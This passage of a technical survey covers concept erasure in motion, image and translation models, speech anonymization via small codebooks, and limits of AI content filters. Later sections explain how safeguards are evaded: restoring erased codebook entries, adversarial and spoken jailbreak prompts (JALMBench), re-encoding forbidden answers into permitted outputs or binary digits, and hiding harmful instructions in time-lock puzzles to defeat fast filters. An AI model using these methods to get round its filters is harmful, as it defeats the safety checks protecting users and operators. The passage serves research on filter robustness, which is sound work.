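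The word list that defines violence adds to the problem. If a punch is described only as an arm moving back and then forward, the software counts it as safe, which lowers the scores of the codes that make it up. This probably doesn't happen often, because each motion has about three descriptions and a listed word in any of them marks it as violent.

De Matteis and colleagues tested an indirect prompt about a man who swings his right leg back and forth. The model with LCR seemed to avoid the kick, while the model with UCE did not. This result is encouraging and plausible, because if the transformer chooses a kick code, the replacement works however the user phrased the request. But they tested only one such prompt, and it concerned kicks, for which they had already found dedicated codes. They report no success rate for indirect prompts and no such test for punches.

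Someone who can download the edited model could easily undo the edit if the original codebook is public. The transformer still outputs the token for a kick, so copying a few of the original vectors back into the codebook would restore the kick. The researchers acknowledge that the same technique can make a model more violent if someone uses it to remove safe actions.

### Why erasure in image models changes the weights

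Autoregressive image models generate a picture token by token, and each token usually stands for a small patch. Researchers who remove concepts such as nudity or a brand from these models have changed the weights of the network that predicts the tokens. The reasons they give for the task's difficulty may also explain why replacing codes would work less well for pictures than for kicks in motion models.

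One difficulty is that a patch covers only a small area and can belong to many subjects. A smooth beige patch might be part of a face, a wall or a beach. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *EAR* that most tokens in a picture are unrelated to the concept a developer wants to erase, and that training on them damages the model without helping the erasure. Overwriting the beige code to remove faces would likewise damage images of walls and beaches.

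The opposite difficulty is that different patches can serve the same purpose. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) explain in *OBLIVIATE* that a picture can often continue with any of several similar-looking tokens, and that a model can draw the same logo with different combinations of tokens. If a developer removed the codes used in one version of the logo, the model could still draw it with others.

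Some image models don't even have a stored list of codes to edit. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, worked with Infinity, a model that keeps only the sign of each number in a vector:

q = sign(z) / √d

Here z is the encoder's vector and d is how many numbers it contains. For example, (0.9, −0.3, 0.2, −0.7) becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Every combination of signs is a possible code, so four numbers give 16 codes and d numbers give 2^d. The model computes these codes from the formula, so there is no table in which a developer could overwrite one.

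### How the training works

Fan and colleagues first tried ESD, an existing method for diffusion models, on the autoregressive model Janus-Pro. It degraded the pictures, and after it erased "nudity", prompts with the word "naked" still produced nude images. Their own method, EAR, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept. It trains the model to respond to the prompt with the concept as the original model responds to the one without it. To avoid disturbing unrelated patches, EAR adds up the error over a window of neighboring tokens and skips the window if the total is small.

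EAR cut the share of prompts that produced nudity from 57.7% to 24.8%. It reduced recognizable churches from 100% to 11% and paintings in the style of Van Gogh from 100% to 8%. Training the model to remove nudity also nearly doubled the FID on ordinary prompts, from 25.4 to 50.4, so the pictures became much less realistic.

Shakibania and colleagues train on the whole picture at once. Their method, Obliviate, has the original model draw a picture of the unwanted concept. At each token of that picture, it calculates the original model's logits twice, once with the concept c as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The target for training is

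z(target) = z(empty) − η × (z(c) − z(empty))

where η sets the strength. Suppose the model is drawing a drinks can and has three candidate patches for the next position.

| Patch | Logit with "Coca-Cola logo" | Logit with empty prompt | Target with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lettering on red | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain red | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gray background | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original model would draw the lettering with a probability of 84%. In the target, that falls to 2%, and plain red rises from 11% to 96%. The prompt doesn't affect the gray patch's logit, so its target logit stays the same. Training adjusts all the probabilities to match the target, which also reduces the chance of other patches that draw part of the logo. It does this only in the context of the unwanted concept, so the patch with white lettering on red remains available for a stop sign, whereas a codebook edit would affect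 stop signs too.

The researchers compared Obliviate with negative prompting, which changes no weights and is therefore an interface edit. While the model generates a picture, the software also calculates the logits for the unwanted concept and pushes the scores away from them. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which automatic detectors found the unwanted content.

| Model | Method | Nudity, risky prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Gore | Coca-Cola |
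|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 45.8 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| | Negative prompting | 17.7 | 35.8 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| | Obliviate | 3.7 | 3.2 | 39.1 | 5.2 |
| Emu3-Gen | None | 45.9 | 82.1 | 86.9 | 98.7 |
| | Negative prompting | 10.3 | 24.2 | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| | Obliviate | 5.0 | 11.6 | 56.8 | 4.1 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 62.1 | 55.8 | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| | Negative prompting | 18.5 | 19.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 |
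| | EAR | 28.3 | 11.6 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| | Obliviate | 18.1 | 1.1 | 77.8 | 0.2 |

Training beat the interface edit, usually by a wide margin, in every comparison except nudity from risky prompts on Janus-Pro, where the two were almost equal. Neither approach removed gore reliably. Changing the weights did not always work, since EAR left the Coca-Cola logo in 86% of the pictures.

The wording of the concept greatly affected the training. On Liquid, erasing "Coca-Cola logo" left the brand in 5.2% of pictures, while erasing a detailed description of the white lettering on a red background left it in 54.5%. For nudity, though, a longer description worked better than a short one. Obliviate became less effective as the researchers erased more things at once. When they erased one or two kinds of object, none of the erased objects appeared in the test pictures, but when they erased five, the objects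 appeared in 48%.

The adversarial prompts came from an existing collection and were not designed to defeat Obliviate. Shakibania and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against it for future work.

### Where Infinity keeps a concept

Infinity first generates a picture at low resolution, then adds detail in several rounds. Zhong and colleagues found that training each round separately caused small errors to accumulate until the picture collapsed. Their method, S-VARE, therefore gives the model being trained the tokens that the original model produced for a harmless version of the prompt. Training also ignores any token with at most a quarter of its signs wrong.

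S-VARE reduced the number of exposed intimate body parts that a detector found in a set of test pictures from 158 to 5. It also reduced the number of harmless body parts, such as feet, from 112 to 57. The success rate of adversarial prompts of the same type as in the table above fell from 75.9% to 7.4%. These prompts were written for diffusion models, so attacks designed for Infinity might succeed more often.

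*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the words for a concept influenced the picture at each network layer, round and position in the picture. The influence began in the early, coarse rounds and was concentrated in a few positions. It involved several layers, so a concept was not confined to one part of the network.

They then fine-tuned a larger version of Infinity at only the 5% of places with the strongest influence. Detections of nudity fell from 211 to 75, compared with 82 for S-VARE and 163 for EAR, and picture quality hardly changed. Replacing the text input at those places with a neutral prompt, without any training, lowered detections to 55 but raised FID from 29.3 to 52.4. As with LCR, the training-free edit suppressed the concept effectively, but the loss of quality was much greater in pictures.

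### A classifier with removable memory

Motion and image models learn their codes during ordinary training, and nobody designs those codes to be deleted. In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023) used a design that makes deletion easier, the discrete key-value bottleneck. Their models only classify images, but they show how well a codebook can be made to separate categories.

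An existing, frozen image model turns a picture into a vector. The bottleneck projects this vector into 256 smaller ones and looks up each in its own codebook of 4,096 entries, each with a key and a value. It finds the nearest key, or the nearest few, in each codebook, and the average of all the retrieved values determines the answer. Training changes only the values, and each picture updates only the values it selects. Most of what the model learns about cars therefore stays in entries that pictures of cars use.

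To remove a category without further training, the researchers run its training pictures through the model and record which keys it selects most often. They then set the distance to those keys to infinity so that the model cannot choose them. It selects the next-nearest keys instead, whose values point to other categories.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the model at first recognized 96.5% of the pictures in the category to be forgotten and 92.6% of the others. After the researchers blocked between 170,000 and 180,000 entries, accuracy on the forgotten category fell to zero and accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, to 92.9%. Blocking the entries selected by about 3,400 of the category's 5,000 training pictures was enough to make the model forget the category.

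Even in this favorable design, a single category took up about a sixth of the model's roughly one million entries, so one concept did not correspond to one code. The edit worked because few of those entries mattered to the other categories.

The researchers compared the method with retraining from scratch and with SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forgotten category and match it elsewhere. Both comparison methods used a simple linear layer in place of the bottleneck. All three methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the remaining categories for one of the two frozen image models they tested.

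| Collection | Blocking entries | SCRUB | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.36% | +1.62% | +1.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.20% | −0.91% | −0.39% |
| LACUNA-100 (faces) | −0.17% | −1.10% | −2.03% |
| ImageNet-1k | +0.15% | +7.31% | +5.16% |

Blocking entries caused the smallest change in every case, which the researchers count as an advantage. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, however, the other methods improved accuracy on the remaining categories, so the smallest change was not the best result. The clearest benefit of blocking is that it takes little computation. SCRUB needed about 7,000 times as much on ImageNet-1k. Blocking is limited in how many categories it can remove without harming the rest. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining categories began to fall markedly after the researchers had removed six to eight of the hundred.

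The method cannot remove a single picture, because an edit removes something only when the nearest remaining alternative means something else. If the software blocks only the entries selected for one picture of a car, the next-nearest keys also belong to cars, and the model still recognizes the picture. Similarly, when Latitude banned " Paris", GPT-3 wrote " par" instead.

Shah and colleagues also trained the edited models for ten more rounds on the categories they wanted to keep, and accuracy on the forgotten category stayed at zero. This shows that ordinary further training doesn't undo the edit. It doesn't test relearning, because the model never saw another example of the forgotten category, and an attacker would supply such examples. Relearning would probably be easy, because the edit doesn't change the frozen image model in front of the bottleneck, which the researchers say may still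 hold information about the category.

### Deleting "love" from a translation model

In *CODEUNLEARN*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) put a similar codebook into T5-small, an older and very small language model, and trained it to translate books from English into French. The codebook has 25,000 codes and sits at the third layer of the part of the network that reads the English text. At each position, the model replaces that layer's output with the sum of the eight codes most similar to it, so the later layers receive information about the sentence only through those codes.

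The researchers trained the codebook together with the rest of the model, so the model depends on the codebook and works badly without it. If they had added the codebook to a finished model, anyone could have removed it and recovered the original.

To delete the topic of love, they proceeded as follows.

1. They collected 500 sentences that contain the word "love".
2. They made a second version of each sentence in which an unrelated word replaces "love".
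3. For each code, they compared how often it was active in the two sets:

R = log2( (f(love) + ε) / (f(control) + ε) )

4. They deleted every code that was more common in the first set, if a statistical test gave a probability below 5% that the difference was due to chance.

Here f is the share of cases in which the code is active, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A code that is active in 30% of the "love" cases and 5% of the controls has an R of about 2.6. The second set of sentences clearly improves on LCR's comparison because both sets have the same grammar and setting, so the codes that differ should relate to love and not just to the kind of novel that discusses it.

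The researchers could widen the search by also counting codes that were similar to the layer's output but not among the top eight. For "love", they deleted 16 codes with the narrowest search and 207, or 0.8% of the codebook, with the widest. The next table shows how much of its improvement from training the model lost when they deleted the codes found by the widest search for each of seven words. The improvement is measured in BLEU, which scores overlap with human wording. A loss of 100% means the model translates no better than it did before it was trained for the task.

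| Word | Codes deleted | Loss on sentences with the word | Loss on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 207 | 113% | 38% |
| Julien | 255 | 113% | 66% |
| Captain | 137 | 72% | 10% |
| poor | 151 | 71% | 27% |
| wish | 217 | 145% | 88% |
| white | 179 | 157% | 10% |
| black | 190 | 85% | 16% |

The loss was always greater on sentences with the word, but the side effects were often severe. Deleting "wish" removed most of what the model had learned about translating any sentence. Deleting "black" even caused a larger loss on unrelated sentences than on those with the word, according to one of the other three quality measures. Some of the damage may come from the statistical test, because testing thousands of codes at a 5% threshold lets some pass by chance, and deleting those harms the model for no benefit.

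After the topic's codes were removed, the model used the most similar remaining codes, which usually had the wrong meaning. In one sentence, a woman's efforts "to love him" became efforts to receive him, and in another, the name Julien became "M. Rochester", presumably the character from *Jane Eyre*. Unlike many token bans, which lead to respellings, this removes the word itself. But the model doesn't leave a gap or refuse, and a user who can't read English would not notice that the translation was wrong.

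Deleting "love" also worsened translations of sentences with "like", although the researchers had not searched for codes related to "like". Wu and colleagues regard this as a success because they want to remove a concept and not just a word. This would be useful for a dangerous topic, since a paraphrased request would also be more likely to fail. But it also makes the damage hard to limit, because people use "like" for many things besides affection.

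Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn the topic. They argue that the way their codebook stores information makes the original text harder to reconstruct, and joint training does prevent someone from just removing the codebook. But an attacker could fine-tune the edited model on a few hundred sentences about love, training the remaining codes to represent the missing meaning. How many training steps this would take is unknown, and for a model that people can download, that matters more than how badly the model translates "love" right after the edit.

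## Small speech codebooks that discard the speaker's identity

To remove kicks from motion models, researchers overwrote a few entries in a finished codebook. Speech researchers who want to discard a speaker's identity make the codebook very small before training begins, so that the model has enough codes for the words in a recording but few left for the voice.

Small speech codebooks are meant to anonymize speakers by making a recording sound as if someone else had spoken the same words. Voice assistants usually send their users' speech to company servers, where software can work out a speaker's identity, age or emotional state from it. Anonymized speech would still be ordinary audio that the company's speech recognition software can process. The method doesn't hide names or addresses that the speaker says.

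### Measuring privacy and usefulness

Researchers test an anonymizer by playing an attacker who has recordings of known people and tries to identify which of them is speaking in an anonymized recording. The attacker's software gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals the miss rate.

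Suppose the attacker tests 100 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 100 pairs from different speakers. At an equal error rate (EER) of 30%, the software misses 30 of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly matches 30 of the different-speaker pairs. A higher EER means more privacy, up to 50%, where the software does no better than chance.

The usual measure of usefulness is the word error rate (WER), which comes from running speech recognition software on the anonymized recordings:

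WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words in the correct text. If it transcribes "the cat sat on the mat" as "the cat sat on mat", it has left out one of the six words, and the WER is 17%.

### Features that were supposed to carry only words

Many anonymizers split a recording into three parts:

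- word features, a series of vectors from inside a speech recognizer
- the pitch of the voice over time
- a speaker vector that summarizes how the voice sounds

The software replaces the speaker vector with a different one, and a synthesizer combines it with the word features and pitch to produce speech. This hides the speaker only if the word features and pitch contain nothing that identifies a person. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, cite a finding from *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) that the word features alone identified a speaker among 921 with 96.8% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

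Traces of the speaker's voice remain because the recognizer is trained to tell speech sounds apart, and nothing in that training removes information about the voice. Each vector has 256 numbers, far more than it takes to specify a speech sound, which leaves room for those traces. The synthesizer then reproduces them in the supposedly anonymous recording.

### Training a recognizer through a codebook

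Champion and colleagues placed a codebook inside the recognizer, near its end. For each frame, a short slice of sound, the model replaces the vector h with the nearest codebook entry e. The later layers of the recognizer receive only that entry, and so does the synthesizer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

recognition error + Σ‖h − e‖² + 0.25 × Σ‖h − e‖²

The last two terms contain the same distance, but the second updates only the codebook entries, moving them toward the vectors they replace, while the third updates only the recognizer's layers, keeping their vectors close to the entries. The choice of the nearest entry jumps instead of changing smoothly, so training can't calculate how a small change in h would affect the result. Instead, it passes corrections back to the earlier layers as if h and e were the same.

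The method is partly a form of weight training, because the layers before the codebook learn which differences between sounds get separate entries.

The capacity formula gives a limit of 8 bits per frame for a codebook of 256 entries, 7 for 128, 6 for 64 and 5.6 for 48. Without a codebook, the 256 numbers in each vector would take up 8,192 bits at the usual 32-bit precision, although much of that space is redundant.

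English has roughly 40 distinct speech sounds, so 48 entries are enough for about one per sound. The codebook would need about 80 to also record whether a high or a low voice made each sound. Training rewards only speech recognition, so the entries go mainly to differences between sounds. Two people's versions of "ah" can then get the same entry, so the synthesizer can't distinguish them. Real entries don't match speech sounds this neatly, but training still favors differences between sounds over differences between voices.

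If speech codes don't record a vocal detail, combining them can't recover it, whereas a chat model whose swear-word tokens have been deleted can still spell those words with other tokens.

However, the limit applies to each frame, and a recording has many. At 50 frames a second, ten seconds of speech can still carry about 2,800 bits through a 48-entry codebook, while picking one speaker out of 921 takes only about 10 bits. The formula therefore can't guarantee privacy. Privacy depends on what the recognizer has learned to leave out, which researchers can test only by attacking it.

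### What smaller codebooks cost

Champion and colleagues converted every recording to the same target voice. Their attacker knew this and trained speaker verification software on other speech that had gone through the same anonymizer. The table shows results on two collections of people reading aloud, VCTK and LibriSpeech (audiobooks), with error rates in percent.

| Version | Bits per frame | VCTK: EER | VCTK: WER | LibriSpeech: EER | LibriSpeech: WER |
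|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | – | 2.7 | 12.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Standard anonymizer of 2022 | – | 20.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Small recognizer, no codebook | – | 10.8 | 19.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 256 entries | 8 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| 128 entries | 7 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 64 entries | 6 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 | 12.4 |
| wav2vec2, no codebook | – | 12.1 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| wav2vec2, 48 entries | 5.6 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 4.5 |

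On VCTK, adding a codebook of 256 entries raised the equal error rate (EER) of speaker verification by 12.1 points and the word error rate (WER) of speech recognition by 5. Shrinking the codebook to 64 entries raised the EER by another 7.1 points and the WER by another 5, so the second step added less privacy for the same increase in word errors.

The small recognizer was a weak starting point. Without a codebook, it did worse on both measures than the standard anonymizer, which also has none. To save time, Champion and colleagues had trained the small recognizer on only about a sixth as much data. They had also taken the word features from an earlier layer.

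Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, retrained the 64-entry version on the full amount of data. Its WER on VCTK fell from 29.1% to 16.7%, and its EER rose slightly, to 32.5%. Its EER was then about 12 points higher than that of the standard anonymizer trained on the same data, and its WER was less than 4 points higher. Most of the earlier increase in WER had come from the recognizer's limited training.

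The versions with wav2vec2, a large speech model pretrained on 24,100 hours of unlabeled recordings, support this explanation. With its help, a codebook of 48 entries raised the EER from 12.1% to 28.0% and the WER from 7.8% to only 10.0%. A stronger recognizer can evidently fit the words into fewer codes.

Both wav2vec2 versions had a lower WER on VCTK than the original speech, but Champion warns against concluding that anonymization makes speech clearer. The anonymizer had been trained on far more speech than the test's recognizer, so it worked like a filter that cleans up the audio before recognition.

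Adding random noise to the word features is an alternative to using a codebook. Champion found a noise level that gave the same word error rate (WER) on VCTK as the best codebook version, 9.9%. On LibriSpeech, the same noise level gave a WER 16.6 points higher than the codebook, so a codebook seems to need less adjustment for each new set of recordings. But both collections contain clean speech, and Champion and colleagues report that the codebook version becomes much less useful in noisy surroundings.

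Word error rates also don't measure how natural the speech sounds. In *DarkStream* (2025), an anonymizer for live speech, a 256-entry codebook improved privacy substantially but made the speech sound worse.

### Pitch travels outside the codebook

The synthesizer receives the pitch separately so the new voice keeps the original speaker's intonation. Champion and colleagues shifted and stretched the pitch curve to match the target voice's average and range, but this keeps the curve's shape, which differs between people.

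In one of Champion's tests, an attacker given only the pitch reached an equal error rate (EER) of 19.9% on LibriSpeech. The complete system with a 48-entry codebook had an only slightly lower EER of 17.5%, so pitch probably revealed most of what leaked about the speaker's identity. This may also explain why the 48-entry version was no more private than the 64-entry version.

When Champion and colleagues added random noise to the pitch, the EER on VCTK rose from 28.0% to 40.8%, while the WER rose only from 10.0% to 10.3%. The speech recognizer hardly relied on pitch, but human listeners do, and the researchers acknowledge that the noise makes the speech less natural and harder for them to understand.

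Rounding the pitch to 16 levels, or 4 bits, worked almost as well. The EER was 39.8% and the WER 9.9%, and the speech sounded more natural in informal listening tests. The 16 levels amount to a second small codebook for the pitch, which had bypassed the first.

On LibriSpeech, neither change raised the EER above 23.4%. The speakers in this dataset recorded long audiobook sessions, so each person's recordings are unusually alike. Speech rate and other reading habits can also help an attacker identify the speaker, and using one code per frame preserves much of the timing.

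A larger codebook can come with more privacy. *Speaker Anonymization Using Neural Audio Codec Language Models* (Panariello, Nespoli and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,000 entries for the content of the speech, or 13.3 bits per token. The system doesn't pass on the pitch curve. A language model generates new sound tokens from the content tokens and a tokenized sample of another person's voice. The system's EER on VCTK was 45.5%, compared with 28.0% for the 48-entry system, but its WER was also higher, at 18.9%.

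The two EERs are not strictly comparable, because this attacker did not know which replacement voice the system had chosen. They still suggest that the size of one codebook matters less than the other information that reaches the synthesizer.

### The VoicePrivacy challenges

Since 2020, researchers have compared anonymizers in a series of competitions called the VoicePrivacy challenges. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the third, held in 2024, which drew 36 systems from 13 teams. The organizers supplied six baseline systems, and two of them, B5 and B6, use the codebook method. B5 includes wav2vec2, and B6 has a smaller recognizer.

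This challenge also tested whether software could still recognize the speaker's emotion. Random guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time. The table shows percentages, with privacy and word errors measured on LibriSpeech.

| System | EER | WER | Emotions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| B1, no codebook | 6.1 | 2.9 | 42.8 |
| B6, codebook with smaller recognizer | 21.2 | 9.1 | 36.1 |
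| B5, codebook with wav2vec2 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 38.2 |
| B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8 | 4.4 | 37.6 |
| B5 with smoothed and noisy pitch | 33.1 | 4.3 | 38.5 |
| Speech to text and back | 49.5 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

B5 was the most private of the six baselines. It preserved most of the words but lost most of the emotion. Its EER is about twice the 17.5% that Champion and colleagues had measured for a very similar system on LibriSpeech, but the challenge used different attack software, so the method may not have improved.

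The most private system transcribed each recording and had a synthetic voice read out the text. Text preserves even less of the speech than a small codebook does, because it also drops the pitch, the timing and most of the accent. Losing these removed the emotion too, and emotion recognition fell close to chance.

The two versions of B5 with altered pitch suggest that high EERs can be misleading. Smoothing the pitch raised the EER to 42.8%, but smoothing it and then adding noise gave only 33.1%. If both versions smoothed the pitch in the same way, the noise can't have added information about the speaker, so a perfect attacker would do no better against the noisy version. The attack software probably learned poorly from the smoothed speech, which made that system look more private than it was.

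### Stronger attackers

Because an EER depends on the attacker, the organizers held a separate contest for attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 11 teams on seven anonymizers, three of which, including B5, use the codebook method. The best attackers lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of their original values. They generally did this by using better speaker recognition models and adapting them to anonymized speech.

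For B5, a cut of that size would lower the EER from 34.3% to between 19% and 26%. This is still far above the 4.6% for original speech, so the codebook makes recognition harder. But a third or more of the apparent gap between 4.6% and 34.3% may have come from a weak attacker.

The organizers concluded that the best anonymizers still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. In the later account of the 2024 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues reported EERs for the four strongest systems as above 20% in one passage and below 20% in another. "Above 20%" fits better, since a 44% cut in EER would leave even the lowest of the four at about 23%.

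An EER is also an average, so it can look good while people with distinctive voices remain easy to identify. Attackers can use other clues, such as how long a speaker holds certain sounds.

Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues introduced an attacker first trained on about 9,000 hours of speech converted from one voice to another in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. They kept B5 as a baseline and dropped B6, which was similar but no better. EERs from this stronger attacker are not directly comparable with those from 2024, as *LiveAnon* (2026) points out.

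Some researchers seek a mathematical limit on what any attacker could learn, which a codebook this size doesn't provide. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) presents an anonymizer with such a guarantee and reports an EER of up to 41.2% against the 2024 attacker. The guarantee's strength depends on its privacy budget, which sets how much information may leak.

### Spoken requests to chat models

Discrete speech codes may also affect whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Some models that accept speech convert it into tokens and process them alongside text tokens. Others use a continuous encoder, which gives the model vectors without matching them to a codebook. Much of these models' safety training uses text, so developers need it to carry over to speech.

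In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. The researchers examined three models more closely.

| Model | Speech input | Harmful answers to text | Harmful answers to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% |
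| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 6.9% | 7.3% |

GLM-4-Voice turns every 0.08 seconds of speech into a token and was trained on sequences that mix speech with text. It responded almost equally to spoken and written requests, and its internal activations for the two overlapped. In LLaMA-Omni, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate when the requests were text but formed a single cluster when they were speech, so its text safety training had little basis for distinguishing harmful spoken requests from harmless ones.

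Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's safety on text carries over to speech better with discrete tokens trained together with text than with continuous encoders, unless developers explicitly correct the encoders. The comparison between GLM-4-Voice and LLaMA-Omni supports this. However, another table in the paper gives GLM-4-Voice a rate of 26.4% for speech, which would widen its gap between text and speech from 0.8 to 7.7 percentage points.

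Qwen2-Audio fits this pattern less well, because it takes continuous input but had just as small a gap and gave far fewer harmful answers. Across the open models, the average rate for spoken requests was 24.8% for the three with discrete tokens and 25.9% for the seven with continuous encoders. Four of those seven did better than every discrete model. Two of the discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, were safer with speech than with text, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of speech.

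Training that links speech to text therefore seems to matter more than whether the input is discrete. GLM-4-Voice combined this training with discrete input, so its results can't separate the two effects. A proper test would train the same language model on the same data, once with discrete input and once with continuous input.

Neither kind of input protected the models against deliberate attacks. The strongest attack, which repeatedly rewrote a request and converted it to speech, succeeded 96.2% of the time on average across the 12 models.

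## When permitted pieces add up to forbidden content

A language model can respell a banned word, the phrase "red liquid" in a prompt can produce a picture of blood, and two harmless arm movements can combine into a punch. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give a general argument for why such gaps are hard to close. It covers both re-encoding, in which a model writes forbidden content in another form, and combination, in which a user collects harmless answers and puts them together outside the model.

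### A permitted string with a forbidden meaning

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that passes a string if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for example with a refusal. Some rules concern only the string itself, such as a ban on listed slurs, and software can check these perfectly. Others concern its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud. The argument about re-encoding shows why checking the output alone can't fully enforce a rule about meaning. It has three premises:

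1. Re-encoding preserves meaning. If a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy is equally forbidden when the reader can decrypt it.
2. The model can follow instructions to re-encode its answer before writing it out.
3. The filter receives only the output and has no information about which codes the reader knows.

Suppose a model has four possible outputs. "Soup" and "bread" are permitted, while A and B are forbidden. A user tells the model to write "soup" for A and "bread" for B. When the model writes "soup", the filter can't tell whether the word means soup or A. If the filter has to block everything that might be forbidden text in code, it must also block "soup" and "bread". The proof pairs forbidden strings with permitted ones in the same way to show that a consistent filter must permit either every output or none.

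This conclusion depends on a very strict standard. A filter that accepts a small risk can let "soup" through, because nearly everyone who writes it means soup. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover filters that examine the prompt and the output together. Such a filter could often find the instructions for the code in the prompt.

Prompts that contain programs are hard to judge in their own way. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but antivirus developers face much the same problem in practice.

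### What a ban costs in length

A 100-token message from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens carries at most about 1,697 bits, so 1,697 binary symbols are enough to give every possible message its own sequence. With k permitted symbols, the length needed is

L = 100 × log2(128,256) / log2(k), rounded up

| Symbols still permitted | Length needed for any 100-token message |
|---|---|
| 127,852 (after deleting 404 tokens) | 101 |
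| 256 | 213 |
| 10 | 511 |
| 2 | 1,697 |
| 1 | impossible |

Banning symbols from a vocabulary makes messages longer but doesn't reduce what they can express, as long as two symbols remain. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point with a filter that permits only two complete outputs. A user could assign 0 to one and 1 to the other, then ask for a forbidden answer one binary digit at a time, using a separate conversation for each digit.

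The calculation shows only that a code exists. The model must also be able to write the longer form, and the reader must be able to decode it. If a model writes each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of writing 100 symbols without an error but only an 18% chance of writing 1,697 without one. Repetition and error correction can help, but they make the message even longer. Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle with their two-output scheme but expected later models with better access to programming tools to manage it.

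A developer can prevent such codes by permitting only a small set of approved answers and restricting the questions. Glukhov and colleagues describe approved templates for an email assistant, with blanks for names and dates. In the strictest version, a table of questions and answers could replace the model. The table would be easier to check for safety but much less useful.

### Filters that run faster than the model

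The counting argument leaves out computing time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that depends on it, for prompt filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its weights. They show that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

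The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. To solve the best-known version, a computer squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes.

If n = 33 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings modulo n give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can skip most of this work. The squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, and cryptographers believe that nobody can take the shortcut without knowing the primes.

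In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the instruction, but the filter does not.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption about speed by noting that companies usually choose filters much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would add cost and delay. A second theorem covers filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm takes far longer still to assess, as with the eventual effects of a complicated business plan. An output filter is easy to build for harm that can be easily recognized.

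Both theorems prove only that a bad case exists, so they give no failure rate for filters on real models. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof, which searches prompts for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds, may seem contrived. Still, the theorems show that no fast external filter, including one as simple as a word list, is guaranteed to work for every model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Their proof concerns only what external filters can't do, so it doesn't show that safety training will succeed.

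### What bans and filters still achieve

All these arguments depend on a user who wants the forbidden content and will work to get it. Most users of a story generator don't want slurs and won't agree on a code with the model to get them. For these users, a ban on listed words keeps the model from producing those words by accident, as intended.

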